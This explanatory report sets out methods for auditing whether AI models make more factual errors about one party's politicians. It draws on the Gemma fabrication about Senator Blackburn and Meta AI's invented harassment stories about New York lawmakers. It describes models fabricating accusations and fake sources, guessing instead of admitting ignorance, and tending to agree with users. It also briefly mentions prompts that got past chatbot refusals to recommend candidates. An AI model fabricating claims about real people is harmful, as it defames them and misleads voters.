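# Measuring whether AI models make more factual errors about politicians of one party than another

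## The question and the cases that raised it

An audit of political accuracy tests whether an AI model makes more factual errors about politicians of one party than about politicians of another. The auditor asks the model the same kinds of questions about many politicians, scores the answers and compares the results by party. The models are large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta AI. They write fluent answers about almost anyone in public life, and some of those answers are false. In the United States, the suspicion that models make more of these errors about one party has rested largely on single incidents. Neither of the two described here, from 2025 and 2024, can settle whether that suspicion is correct.

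### Gemma and Senator Blackburn

On October 29, 2025, Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, told Google executive Markham Erickson at a Senate hearing that the company's AI systems repeatedly generated false and malicious stories about conservatives. Her example was Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist who sued Google for libel. *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (Calvert, 2026) examines his suit. Erickson answered that "hallucinations", the industry's word for plausible but false model output, were a known issue and that Google was working to reduce them.

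By the next day Blackburn had an example about herself, which she reported in a letter to Google's chief executive (Blackburn, 2025). When asked "Has Marsha Blackburn been accused of rape?", Gemma, a family of small models that Google releases for developers to build on, produced a false story about a 1987 campaign for the Tennessee state senate, a sexual relationship with a state trooper, and allegations by the trooper that she had pressed him to get her prescription drugs and that the relationship involved non-consensual acts. The campaign took place in 1998, and neither the trooper nor the accusation existed. Gemma also supplied links to news articles, but they led to error pages or unrelated stories.

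Blackburn then made the much broader claim that there was a "consistent pattern of bias against conservative figures." She said false or disparaging content disproportionately affected conservative leaders, candidates and commentators, whether Google intended this or biased training data caused it.

Within two days, Google removed Gemma from AI Studio, its web tool for building AI applications, but kept the model available to developers through a programming interface. According to a TechCrunch account that Senator Blackburn's office reprinted in *Google Pulls Gemma from AI Studio* (2025), Google said on X that people who were not developers had been asking Gemma factual questions in AI Studio, a use it had never intended. The withdrawal was temporary, and The Next Web (2026) reported in April 2026 that AI Studio offered the larger versions of Gemma 4. In a written reply to Blackburn, which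 Axios obtained and quoted in *Google responds to Sen. Blackburn in AI "hallucination" clash*, Google rejected the charge of bias. Karan Bhatia, the company's head of government affairs, called the false answers a technical problem "impacting users across the political spectrum" and told Blackburn that she could see this by asking the same question about someone non-partisan or with different politics. Bhatia also put part of the blame on small models and on users who enter "a misleading premise".

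The letter is good evidence that Gemma could invent a grave accusation against a sitting senator, but almost no evidence on whether it makes more errors about one party than the other. Blackburn had no answers about Democratic senators to compare with the answer about her, and a reader cannot tell how many questions were asked, or about how many people, to get the two bad answers. If Gemma invented an accusation for one member of Congress in twenty, regardless of party, about 27 of the 535 members would have been falsely accused, and any of them could have written much the same letter. The people were also not chosen at random. Someone who looks for false statements about conservatives will find them, and a Democrat who looked as hard might have found as many examples, or none.

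Google's reply has the same weakness. Asking the same question with a different name, which auditors call a name swap, is a sensible test, but Axios quoted no results from one. A single false accusation against a Democrat would show only that Democrats are falsely accused too, not how often.

A second letter, from Blackburn (2025) on November 19, added a comparison between two Google models. Gemini, Google's flagship, did not invent an accusation when asked the same question as Gemma. Blackburn took this as proof that the harm came from Google's choices rather than the technology. Gemini's answer counts against the idea that such errors are inevitable, but news sites had by then been covering the Gemma story for more than two weeks, and a model with web search could have found that coverage. Either way, a better answer about the same senator from a different model does not show how either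 model treats Democrats.

### Meta AI and the New York lawmakers

The earlier incident was closer to an audit. In April 2024 a reader sent City & State, a magazine that covers New York politics, a screenshot from Meta AI, the chatbot in Facebook Messenger. The user had typed a state lawmaker's name and the words "sexual harassment", and the chatbot had described an incident that never happened. City & State's reporters then tried the same kind of prompt on more than a dozen lawmakers, from both parties and of different genders, as described in *Meta AI falsely claims lawmakers were accused of sexual harassment*. For most of them, Meta AI invented similar stories, with allegations, investigations and punishments such as the loss of committee posts. One reply described a lawmaker resigning in a year when that person did not hold office, and another included a state senator, "Chinedu Ochi",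 who does not exist.

This case had a rough comparison group, and the reporters used roughly the same prompt for everyone, but they did not publish a count by party. A count of victims would also have to be divided by the number of lawmakers tested from each party, because Democrats hold large majorities in both chambers in Albany and a fair sample would include more of them. The reporters chose the names themselves. The replies also changed with the exact wording, the device and whether the user had logged in, so these differences could easily have produced a gap of two or three lawmakers between the parties.

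The test offers slight evidence that a politician's fame may affect how often models invent stories about them. Meta AI invented nothing about Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez or Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader of the US Senate. It did invent stories about State Senator Kristen Gonzalez and Assembly Member Clyde Vanel, who chaired the legislature's panels on internet and technology. All four are Democrats, so party cannot explain the difference, but prominence might. However, this evidence includes only two famous politicians, both members of Congress, so the office could matter as much as the fame. Gemma also invented a story about Blackburn, even though she is fairly well known.

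The wording of the prompt mattered too. When the reporters asked Meta AI directly whether a lawmaker had faced accusations of harassment, it often answered correctly that it could find none. The free version of ChatGPT invented nothing even when given only the name and phrase, but Gemma failed on a direct question. Any statement about how often AI invents scandals should therefore specify the model and the question.

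### How a model answers, and why it can invent

A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. *A practical risk framework for large language model use* describes two stages of training. In pre-training, the model learns to predict text from a vast body of existing writing, up to a cutoff date. In fine-tuning, developers adjust it to follow instructions and be helpful, often by rewarding the answers that people prefer. As a side effect, the model tends to agree with users and avoid contradicting them. When asked about a politician, the model generates a likely continuation of the question rather than looking up the answer in a table of facts, which neither stage provides. Its answer is true to the extent that training made the true continuation the likely one.

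That plausibly explains the Meta AI test, though nobody has examined the model's workings to confirm it. Text that starts with a politician's name and the phrase "sexual harassment" usually goes on to describe an allegation, while a question with a question mark can more easily be followed by "no".

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) gives a more exact explanation of why models invent facts. It starts with the task of sorting statements into valid ones and errors, where half the statements come from the training text and half are random errors. Any language model can do this by marking as valid every statement to which it gives more than a certain probability. The paper proves that a model fresh from pre-training generates errors at a rate of at least about twice its error rate at sorting. Models rarely misspell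 words because spelling follows patterns, which makes it easy to sort. Birthdays follow no pattern, so if the training text does not contain a person's birthday, the model cannot tell the right date from 364 wrong ones. It gives a date anyway, because a date is what usually comes next. In a simplified setting, the paper shows that the share of invented answers should be at least the share of facts that occur exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays occur once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

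Blackburn suggested that biased training data lay behind the story. That is possible, but the proof shows that errors arise even when the training text contains no false statements. A model can invent an accusation without a hostile source if it lacks the relevant facts, and it lacks more of them for politicians about whom little has been written.

Later training partly teaches models to admit such gaps. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a study by Anthropic of the inner workings of one of its Claude models, reported that the model declines to answer by default. A "known entity" signal switches that default off when the name in the question is familiar. The signal can misfire when the model recognises a name but has learned little else about the person, and the model then makes something up. If other models work similarly, the risk of made-up answers may not fall steadily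 as a politician's fame rises. The risk might be higher for a half-familiar name than for an unknown one, and higher for a famous senator's first campaign than for the same senator's recent votes.

However, the tests developers use to judge their models encourage guessing. Most give a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model that always guesses outscores one that abstains when unsure. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found that models expressed doubt in 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. They hedged more often when wrong, but too seldom for a reader to rely on hedging to spot errors.

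Many chatbots can now search the web and write their answers from the pages they find. This helps a great deal with published facts. TechRadar's *Google shutters developer-only Gemma AI model* noted that Gemma lacked the retrieval tools of search-backed models such as Gemini. But search does not eliminate factual errors. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) extends its error analysis to models that search, and some questions have no answer on any page. For example, few websites state that a given state legislator has never faced a harassment complaint, so a model that finds no complaint has to infer that there was none.

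### Errors, refusals and other failures

The Gemma answer contains more than one kind of failure, and an audit has to distinguish them. An *error* is a checkable claim that is false, such as dating a 1998 campaign to 1987. Many errors are only slips, but a *fabrication* is an error in which the model invents an event, quotation, accusation or source, as Gemma did with the trooper's allegations and the news articles.

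A *refusal* is a reply that declines to give the information, either because of a policy or because of a stated lack of knowledge. "I can't discuss allegations against public figures" is a refusal. "I found no such allegation" is an answer, and in Blackburn's case a correct one. A reply that begins with such a statement can still be an error. Twice in City & State's test, Meta AI reported no credible evidence of harassment and then described fake allegations. An *omission* is a well-documented fact left out of an answer that the model otherwise gives, such as a criminal conviction missing from a governor's profile. *Sentiment* is how favourable or unfavourable the wording is, apart from whether it is true. For example, "seasoned legislator" is more favourable than "career politician", though both can accurately describe the same person.

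The *error rate* is the share of checkable claims, or of whole answers, that are false. The choice matters because Gemma's reply was one false answer but contained at least four false claims. The error rate also depends on how refusals are treated. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives results for two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The last two rows below are calculated by dividing the paper's figures.

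| Share of answers | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 24% | 22% |
| Wrong | 75% | 26% |
| Declined | 1% | 52% |
| Wrong, out of questions attempted | 76% | 54% |
| Wrong, out of questions not answered correctly | 99% | 33% |

The newer model's error rate is 26%, 54% or 33%, depending on the denominator. All three rates are in legitimate use. For example, the testing firm Artificial Analysis uses a version of the third as its "hallucination rate" in *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), a test of factual recall in fields such as law, health and business. Current models still have this problem. In autumn 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 had the best recall on that test, with 68% of questions correct, and Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%.

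Whether refusals count in the denominator can change which party has the higher error rate. Suppose a model gets 100 questions about each party. On party A, it gives 20 right answers, 20 wrong answers and 60 refusals. On party B, it gives 70 right answers, 30 wrong answers and no refusals. Party A has the lower error rate per question asked (20% against 30%) but the higher error rate per question attempted (50% against 30%).

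### Three questions that disputes run together

Blackburn wrote that false content disproportionately affected conservatives, and Google replied that its model would treat another name the same way. Both could have been right, because they were answering different questions.

One question is whether users meet more errors about one party. The *raw gap* measures this, with nothing adjusted for:

$$G_{\text{raw}} = \frac{F_A}{N_A} - \frac{F_B}{N_B}$$

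Here $N_A$ is the number of answers about politicians of party A, and $F_A$ is the number of those that are false. $N_B$ and $F_B$ are the same counts for party B. An auditor can count claims instead of answers, as long as they do so for both parties. A positive result means a higher error rate for party A. The raw gap describes what users encounter, so the mix of questions in the audit should resemble what users ask. If most people ask about party leaders, an audit with one question about every backbencher measures a gap that few people will encounter.

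Another question is whether the model treats comparable politicians differently. The *adjusted gap* is the difference between the parties that remains when the auditor compares politicians with similar coverage, office and seniority. Coverage means the amount and quality of text about a politician that the model could learn from or look up. Google's suggested name swap tests for this difference by changing only the politician's name in a question, but swapping an obscure name for a famous one changes the coverage as well as the party.

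Errors also differ in whether they flatter or harm the politician. Crediting a senator with a law someone else wrote is an error, but the senator's office is unlikely to complain to the chief executive about it.

The answers can differ widely. In an invented example, users ask a model 100 questions about each party. Party A has many veterans with heavy coverage, while party B has many newcomers with little.

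| | Party A | Party B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers about well-covered politicians | 80, with 4 false | 40, with 2 false |
| Answers about little-covered politicians | 20, with 5 false | 60, with 15 false |
| All answers | 100, with 9 false | 100, with 17 false |
| False answers that harm the politician | 7 | 5 |
| False answers that flatter the politician | 2 | 12 |

The raw gap is 9% minus 17%, or −8 percentage points, so users see nearly twice as many false answers about party B. The adjusted gap is zero because the error rate is 5% for well-covered politicians and 25% for little-covered ones in both parties. But more of the damaging errors are about party A, seven compared with five for party B. Either party could therefore cite an accurate figure from this table as evidence of bias against it, and the developer could cite another as evidence of neutrality.

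A raw gap of zero does not show that a model is equally accurate about both parties either. With the same mix of questions, a model could have error rates of 5% for party A's well-covered politicians and 30% for the rest, against 2.5% and 15% for party B. Both parties would then have exactly 10 false answers in 100, even though the model is twice as likely to give a false answer about a politician from party A as about a comparable one from party B. The totals match only because a larger share of the questions about party A concern well-covered politicians.

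Which figure matters depends on the complaint. For effects on an election, the relevant figures are the raw gap and the direction of the errors, because false answers affect voters the same way whether or not coverage explains them. For the charge that a company built a model with a political slant, the adjusted gap is much more relevant, although it cannot reveal intent and it depends on what the auditor adjusts for. Blackburn's letter combined several claims, namely that there were more falsehoods, that they were about conservatives in particular, that they were damaging, and that they were possibly deliberate. Each claim needs its own evidence, and one answer from Gemma cannot provide it.

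### Factions and systems with many parties

Blackburn's complaint also covered conservative "leaders, candidates, and commentators" rather than strictly a party, and Starbuck is an activist. The matching comparison group would be liberal leaders, candidates and commentators, and someone would have to decide who belongs in it. Unlike party membership, membership of a *faction*, meaning any political grouping other than a whole party, is often not a matter of public record. An auditor who sorts people into factions after seeing the answers can produce nearly any result.

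Factions are still worth measuring, because a party's average error rate can hide differences between them. Suppose 60 of 100 answers about a party concern its mainstream, with 10% of them false, and 40 concern its insurgent wing, with 25% false. The party's overall error rate is 16%. If the rival party's rate is also 16%, the raw gap between the parties is zero, but the insurgents still have good reason to complain. Some factions also differ in coverage almost by definition. Incumbents get more than challengers, so we should expect a higher raw error rate for challengers in most places, which would favour whichever party holds more seats.

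With more than two parties, there is more than one gap to measure. Six parties make fifteen pairs, and with that many comparisons, one may well show a large gap by chance. An auditor can make fewer comparisons by comparing each party with all the others pooled, or the governing parties with the opposition, and should choose between these before seeing the model's answers. Small parties are hard to measure either way. If a party has only four members of parliament and the model confuses one of them with a namesake, that affects a quarter of the party.

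## Choosing the politicians, the questions and the sample size

An auditor has to decide which politicians to ask about, what to ask, which product to test and who will appear to be asking. Any of these decisions can create or hide a gap in error rates between two parties. The auditor also has to decide how many politicians to include, and often needs more than a whole legislature contains.

### The list of politicians

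The *sampling frame* is the list from which the auditor draws a sample. A full legislature makes a good one, because nobody can accuse the auditor of picking names and every member has official records. However, it leaves out everyone who lost or has not yet run. A list of candidates includes challengers, but it goes out of date as candidates withdraw. Users probably ask most about famous politicians, and answers about them are easy to check because there is so much reliable material, but there are few of them and each is unusual.

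A comparison of parties needs more than one politician from each, however many questions it asks. In *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) put more than 12,000 election questions to twelve models almost every day during the 2024 US campaign, but the only candidates they named were Joe Biden, Kamala Harris and Donald Trump. This was suitable for tracking how models behave over an election season, which was their purpose. But with only one Republican on the list, a reader can't tell a difference between the parties from a difference between Trump and the other two candidates.

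*From Global Benchmarks to Local Evaluations* (2026) tests whether models know the official positions of German parties. It includes all 64 parties that took part in the last four federal elections, with 4,788 positions. A complete list avoids complaints about omitted parties, but if every position counts equally, a party with almost no voters can affect the average as much as a party of government.

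For the raw gap, each politician's weight should match how often users ask about them. AI companies do not publish those numbers, so the auditor would need a stand-in, such as visits to each politician's Wikipedia page. For the adjusted gap, including many obscure politicians from both parties is more useful than matching how often users ask about each one.

If one party holds 80% of a legislature's seats, a random sample of 100 members will contain only about 20 from the other party, which limits the precision of the comparison. Drawing the same number from each party fixes this, as long as the smaller party has enough members.

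### Party and faction labels

An auditor can use official lists to assign most legislators to a party, but not all. Senators Bernie Sanders and Angus King are independents who sit with the Democrats. Representative Jeff Van Drew of New Jersey won election as a Democrat in 2018 and became a Republican about a year later, so his party depends on whether a question is about his 2018 campaign or his current votes. Nebraska's legislature is officially nonpartisan, so its own list shows no parties. These cases are easy to handle if the auditor writes down a rule before seeing any answers.

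Wikidata, a free database edited by volunteers, is convenient for audits that cover several countries. It records politicians' party memberships, often with start and end dates, but little-known politicians are more likely to lack a party entry. An auditor who drops politicians without one ends up with a better-known sample, about which models probably make fewer errors. If one party has more newcomers, dropping them also makes the model look more accurate on that party than it is.

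Other databases describe parties rather than people. ParlGov covers parties, elections and cabinets in the European Union and most other wealthy democracies, so an auditor can use it to sort parties into left and right or government and opposition. V-Party contains experts' ratings of parties' positions and organisation. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026), an audit of political neutrality in two online encyclopedias, cites V-Party along with a dataset on cabinet members. Neither ParlGov nor V-Party identifies which wing of a party a politician belongs to.

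Auditors in the United States can measure legislators' ideology with roll-call scores, which place them on a scale according to how they vote. The best-known version, NOMINATE, places members who tend to vote alike close together. This usually works, but it has placed Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and some of her allies among the moderate Democrats, because they sometimes voted against their party from the left and so voted with Republicans. Roll-call scores also do not exist for challengers who have never held a seat. In parliaments with strict party discipline, the scores mostly separate the government from the opposition. An auditor interested in factions may do better to use membership in a formal group, such as the House Freedom Caucus or the Congressional Progressive Caucus, although the Freedom Caucus does not publish a full list of its members.

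### The questions

A neutral question, such as "What committees does this senator sit on?", presupposes nothing false. A *leading question* suggests or presupposes something, such as a scandal that never happened. Both are worth asking, because people do type leading questions into chatbots. The invented stories about New York lawmakers in 2024, for example, came from prompts that paired a name with "sexual harassment". But an audit needs to report results for the two kinds separately, because the overall gap between parties depends on the mix of questions. Suppose a model has the same error rate for both parties on neutral questions, but its error rate on leading questions is 10 percentage points higher for party B. The overall gap is 1 point if a tenth of the questions are leading and 5 points if half are.

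*Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), by ISD, a think tank that studies disinformation, tested how chatbots answer voters' questions. It used 15 generic prompts about when, where and how to vote, and a separate set of five adversarial prompts per state about past controversies or disputed claims. The same split would work for questions about politicians.

Leading questions can introduce bias because the auditor has to invent the false premises. An invented bribery charge is more believable for a politician with a real history of ethics complaints, so a model is more likely to accept it. An auditor who writes premises for each politician individually may also be influenced by their own politics. It is safer to write a set of premises without any politician in mind and assign them at random.

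Multiple-choice questions are easy to score, and many are available from voting-advice applications, websites that match voters to parties by asking about policy. The parties fill in the same questionnaire, so each party's official answers are available. *Polistemics* (2026), which evaluates models as sources of political information, lists several studies that use these questionnaires to test whether models can identify parties' positions. *From Global Benchmarks to Local Evaluations* likewise scores models against the parties' official responses, which are agree, disagree or neutral.

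However, a model choosing among three options cannot make up people or events, and it can get a third of the answers right by guessing. Only open questions allow the kind of fabrications that led to Blackburn's complaint, but they are much harder to score. They also produce answers of different lengths. A model may write twelve checkable claims about a famous senator and three about a newcomer, so the answer about the senator is more likely to contain at least one error even if the error rate per claim is the same. A length limit reduces this problem but changes what the audit measures. Cen and colleagues asked for at most 100 words and cut answers off after 128 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). They found that many answers from models with web search were cut off before reaching the point, which made those answers look more alike than they were.

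The choice of topics also affects the result. Of the 573 basic questions in the same study, 164 asked for predictions of exit polls and 70 were about the candidates themselves, so an average over all 573 would depend more on exit polls than on the candidates. In an audit of politicians, topics can also favour a party more directly. Members of the majority pass more laws, so a question about laws has more true answers for them. Challengers have no voting record, so a question about their votes is a leading question.

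*Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) found that the political lean it measured in AI models depended on the set of questions used. Most of its eight models agreed more with left-wing parties than with right-wing ones on the questionnaire of Smartvote, a Swiss voting-advice site, but this pattern did not carry over to the paper's other measure. The paper studied agreement with parties rather than factual errors about them. Error rates could plausibly vary with the questions too, so an audit that finds a gap on biographical questions should not claim one on voting records.

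### The product

Most researchers test models through an API, the interface developers use to build a model into their own software. Most users instead type into an app such as ChatGPT, which adds the company's instructions, search tools and sometimes a memory of earlier chats. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) found that results can differ between the two.

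A dispute in October 2026 shows the stakes, although it concerned voting recommendations rather than facts. Convovo, a research and design studio led by Cornell professor Tapan Parikh, asked two models whom to vote for in 479 races for Congress and governor. It used the companies' APIs with web search on and asked about each race three times. According to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026), the prompt told the model to name one candidate and added, "Don't hedge, waffle, or list both sides without deciding." When SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7 named a major-party candidate, it chose the Republican 92% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol chose the Democrat 97% of the time.

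Those percentages exclude refusals. The table uses counts from *AI也有政黨傾向？* (林, 2026), a Taiwanese news report based on Convovo's published data. The smaller entries were calculated by subtraction.

| Answers | Grok 4.7 | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Named the Republican | 952 | 29 |
| Named the Democrat | 86 | 1,082 |
| Named someone else | 24 | 13 |
| Declined | 375 | 313 |
| Total | 1,437 | 1,437 |

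As a share of all answers, Grok still named a Republican 66% of the time and GPT a Democrat 75%. The models weren't just picking likely winners, since GPT picked the Democrat in 57 of 67 heavily Republican districts and Grok picked the Republican in 47 of 72 heavily Democratic ones.

When Convovo put the same question to the consumer apps, both declined to answer. An OpenAI spokesperson objected to the study, saying that the prompt explicitly demanded a recommendation and that "The API doesn't reflect the experience people have when they ask ChatGPT questions." The point about the API is a fair objection to any headline saying that ChatGPT tells people to vote for Democrats, but a weaker one to the study itself, which tested the API and reported that the apps declined. Other companies build products on these APIs, and their users may get answers that ChatGPT would not give. Parikh also told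 TechCrunch that simple prompts got around the apps' refusals and produced recommendations similar to the original ones.

None of this shows that either model makes more factual errors about one party. A recommendation is neither true nor false, and a model could favour Democrats in every race while describing both candidates accurately. An accuracy audit run through the API supports claims only about how the model behaves there.

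Even the API may not give access to the bare model. Each request to Grok included about 1,240 tokens of input that Convovo had not written and could not see or remove. Parikh suspected these were hidden instructions, but nobody outside SpaceXAI knows what the text contained.

Web search also affects what an audit tests. Miyazaki and Thompson (2026) point out in *Inside AI's election news diet* that current facts about a race have to come from pages that the model finds. An audit tests the model together with its sources when search is on, and what the model retained from training when search is off. At TechCrunch's request, Parikh reran 30 races without search, this time giving the candidates' names. GPT still chose the Democrat in 24 of them, but Grok declined to choose in 27. 林 reports a similar result from a larger run, in which Grok declined all three times in 441 of 479 races, compared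 with 43 for GPT.

Parikh concluded that Grok's lean came from its searches. That may be right, but the rerun both removed search and added the candidates' names and parties to the prompt, so Grok might have declined because it saw the party labels. An auditor has to change one setting at a time to separate the two explanations, and Convovo also ran a version with neither search nor names. An accuracy audit has to take the same care before attributing a gap to training data or to search results.

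### Who asks, and when

ChatGPT can draw on a user's earlier conversations, so two people may get different answers to the same question. An auditor using a fresh account misses this variation. A Princeton University team therefore tested real users' accounts for the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026). Between October 31 and November 3, 2026, just before the midterms, 160 ChatGPT users in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine installed a browser extension that sent election questions through their accounts. The extension submitted each question four times, twice with ChatGPT's memory on and twice with it off. Two AI models from different companies then rated the slant of every answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side), with no indication of which answers had used memory.

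ChatGPT's answers to the same question vary, so some of the difference between an answer with memory and one without is due to chance. To subtract that part, the researchers repeated questions and compared the average difference in slant between answers with and without memory with the difference between two answers without memory. The first difference was larger by 0.12 standard deviations, or roughly 0.1 points on the seven-point scale. Answers with memory also moved 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's own party. Only 2 of 576 answers to questions about how to vote contained an outright recommendation.

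These averages are small, but individual answers moved much more. One Democrat in Michigan got an answer rated 0 with memory off and −3 with memory on. The team calls the analysis preliminary and warns that the numbers may change. The analysis also measured slant rather than accuracy, so it doesn't show whether memory affects how many errors ChatGPT makes about either party. If it does, and if the effect also depends on the user's politics, an audit would need users from both parties. Opposite effects in the two groups might cancel out in the overall gap, so the auditor should also report results for each group.

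Recruiting real users is slow and expensive, so many researchers simulate them. In *Consistency AI*, Banyas, Sharma and colleagues (October 2025) asked 19 models for five facts on each of 15 topics, each time giving the model one of 100 invented user profiles with details such as age, sex and occupation. They then used software to measure how similar in meaning the answers to different profiles were, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The models' average scores ranged from 0.79 to 0.91. Answers were most consistent on G7 world leaders and least consistent on the job market.

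This can show whether a model changes its facts to suit the user, but not whether those facts are true. A model that told all 100 users the same falsehood would get an excellent score. It is also unclear how much of the variation came from the profiles, because the researchers left the models' randomness at its default setting and compared answers only across profiles. The Princeton team, by contrast, had a baseline of repeated answers to the same user.

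In a preregistered study, *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, Timoneda (2026) randomly assigned the user's political identity in 7,500 conversations with six AI systems. Random assignment means any systematic difference between the groups must come from the stated identity. The same approach can work outside a two-party system. Miyazaki and Hall varied the gender, region and policy views of invented voters across 36,300 queries to study which of eleven Japanese parties five models recommended.

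The date matters because companies change their models, often without telling anyone. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit of chatbot interfaces, warns that the same model name can therefore refer to different versions over time. The best illustration comes from Cen and colleagues, then at MIT, who asked the same 573 questions in 22 wordings nearly every day from July 23 to November 12, 2024. Some wordings had additions such as "I am a Democrat". Kulp (2025), in *MIT researchers studied 16 million election-related AI responses*, puts the total at more than 16 million answers.

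Most of the answers drifted slightly, but some changed abruptly and stayed changed. One abrupt change, in GPT-4o on October 2, matched an update OpenAI had announced. Another, on September 3, affected several OpenAI and Anthropic models, and the researchers found no explanation. The changes were mild, mostly in wording, and the researchers did not check whether the answers had become more or less accurate. The answers varied from day to day even though the models had no web access and ran on the setting that should remove randomness.

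If an auditor asks about all the Democrats on Monday and all the Republicans on Thursday, and the model is updated in between, the auditor could mistake the effect of the update for a party gap. To avoid this, the auditor can ask about politicians from both parties in a shuffled order and record the model version and time of each answer. The result will still apply only to the version tested. Timoneda found that two releases of Grok handled political questions differently, so an audit of last year's model may not describe this year's.

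### How many answers, and about how many people

Suppose a model gives false answers to 5% of questions about party A and 7% of questions about party B. To find out, an auditor has to ask enough questions that a gap of 2 percentage points stands out from chance. By convention, researchers accept a 5% risk of declaring a gap when there is none. They also aim for 80% *power*, which means that if the gap is real, four out of five such audits would detect it. The number of answers needed for each party is then

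$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \, [p_A(1-p_A) + p_B(1-p_B)]}{(p_A - p_B)^2}$$

where $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the two error rates, 1.96 comes from the 5% risk of a false alarm and 0.84 from the 80% power. With rates of 5% and 7%, $n$ is about 2,200 answers per party. The gap is squared in the denominator, so halving it roughly quadruples the number of answers.

This formula assumes that the answers are independent, and answers about the same politician usually are not. If a model confuses a representative with a namesake, it may get the birthplace, the career and the committee posts wrong together. Twenty answers about this person contain less information than single answers about twenty people. To allow for this, the auditor multiplies the number of answers by the *design effect*:

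$$1 + (m-1)r$$

Here $m$ is the number of questions per politician, and $r$ is the correlation between answers about the same politician. If $r$ is 0, the answers are independent and no adjustment is needed. If $r$ is 1, the answers about a politician are either all right or all wrong, so every question after the first adds no information.

With 20 questions per politician and a correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.2 = 4.8. To detect this gap, the auditor then needs about 10,600 answers per party instead of 2,200. At 20 questions each, that means about 530 politicians per party, which is about twice the number available in the US Congress, where the 535 members include roughly 270 per party.

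| Error rates | Independent answers per party | Politicians per party (m = 20, r = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% and 6% | 8,150 | 1,960 |
| 5% and 7% | 2,210 | 530 |
| 5% and 8% | 1,060 | 250 |
| 5% and 10% | 430 | 100 |

An audit that asked 20 questions about each member of Congress could reliably detect a difference between error rates of 5% for one party and 8% for the other, but not between 5% and 7%. If it found no significant difference, a 2-point gap might still exist.

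Asking more questions about the same politicians helps little. With 100 questions per politician instead of 20, the auditor would still need about 460 politicians per party, and no number of questions would bring that below about 440 (2,210 × 0.2). The 16 million answers collected during the 2024 campaign could not have made up for covering only three candidates. Repeating the same question helps even less, because the answers tend to be nearly the same. For this reason, Cen and colleagues avoided treating their daily answers as separate evidence, noting that some were identical. Convovo's 1,437 answers per model cover only 479 races, but the gap it found was so wide that this hardly matters.

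The number of politicians needed depends heavily on $r$, and 0.2 is an assumption. It would be about right if nine out of ten politicians had an error rate of 2.5% and the tenth had 38%, perhaps because the tenth shares a name with someone else or has had very little coverage. If errors were spread more evenly and $r$ were 0.05, about 215 politicians per party would be enough, and Congress has that many. If $r$ were 0.4, the auditor would need about 950 per party. A sensible auditor would estimate $r$ from a small pilot before setting the size of the main audit.

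Testing many models also raises the chance of a false alarm. If an auditor tests ten models that have no party gap, and the tests are independent, there is a 40% chance that at least one will show a "significant" gap. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* applies the Benjamini–Hochberg correction to its 30 main tests to limit the expected share of false alarms among its findings. An audit of several models or many pairs of parties needs a similar correction, and therefore a larger sample.

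### Claims about only the politicians tested

These numbers apply when the politicians represent a larger group, such as all Republican and Democratic politicians, including future ones. An auditor may want to make a narrower claim, for example that a model makes more errors about current Republican members of Congress than about current Democratic members. If the audit includes every current member, the choice of politicians adds no random error, and the differences between members become part of what the auditor is measuring.

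The results still depend on chance because of the choice of questions and the randomness of the model's answers. If each member's questions are drawn at random from a large pool, the auditor needs about 2,210 × (1 − $r$) answers per party, or about 1,770 when $r$ is 0.2. Seven questions per member of Congress would be enough. If the auditor cares only about a fixed set of questions, the only remaining source of chance is the randomness of the model's answers, which the auditor can reduce as far as the budget allows by asking each question several times.

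A complaint may require only the narrower claim. If a senator says that a chatbot is spreading falsehoods about current Republican members, the charge concerns a fixed group, and a full count of the errors about them would answer it. But the count would not show that the model treats Republicans differently because they are Republicans. Suppose three Republican members happen to share their names with convicted criminals, no Democrat does, and the model confuses the members with the criminals. The gap in errors between the parties would be real, and the members would have good reason to object, but the gap could vanish or change direction when those three left office.

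## Deciding what counts as an error

After collecting a model's answers, an auditor needs a scorer to decide which parts are false. The scorer can be a person, a program or another AI model, and all three make mistakes. If the scorer makes more mistakes about one party's politicians, the audit can show a gap between the parties that isn't in the model's answers.

### Splitting an answer into claims

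An answer often mixes true and false claims. Suppose a model writes about a senator: "She won her seat in 2014 and voted against the 2021 infrastructure bill. A newspaper reported in 2019 that the state was investigating her land deals. She is one of the most extreme members of her party." The scorer splits this into single claims, looks for a reference for each, and labels each claim.

| Claim | Reference | What the scorer finds | Label |
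|---|---|---|---|
| Won her seat in 2014 | Election returns | She won it in 2012 | Contradicted |
| Voted against the 2021 bill | Senate roll call | She voted no | Supported |
| A newspaper reported an investigation in 2019 | News archives | No such report | Unverifiable, or a fabrication |
| One of the most extreme members of her party | None that both parties accept | Nothing to compare with | Not scored |

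The method became standard after Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, asked three AI systems for biographies of 183 people. Paid annotators split each biography into "atomic facts", short statements with one piece of information each, and checked them against Wikipedia. Whole sentences would have been too coarse, because 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts. The score of an answer is

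$$\frac{\text{facts that the reference supports}}{\text{all facts in the answer}}$$

The ChatGPT of the time averaged 58%. The average leaves out refusals, which an audit has to identify separately.

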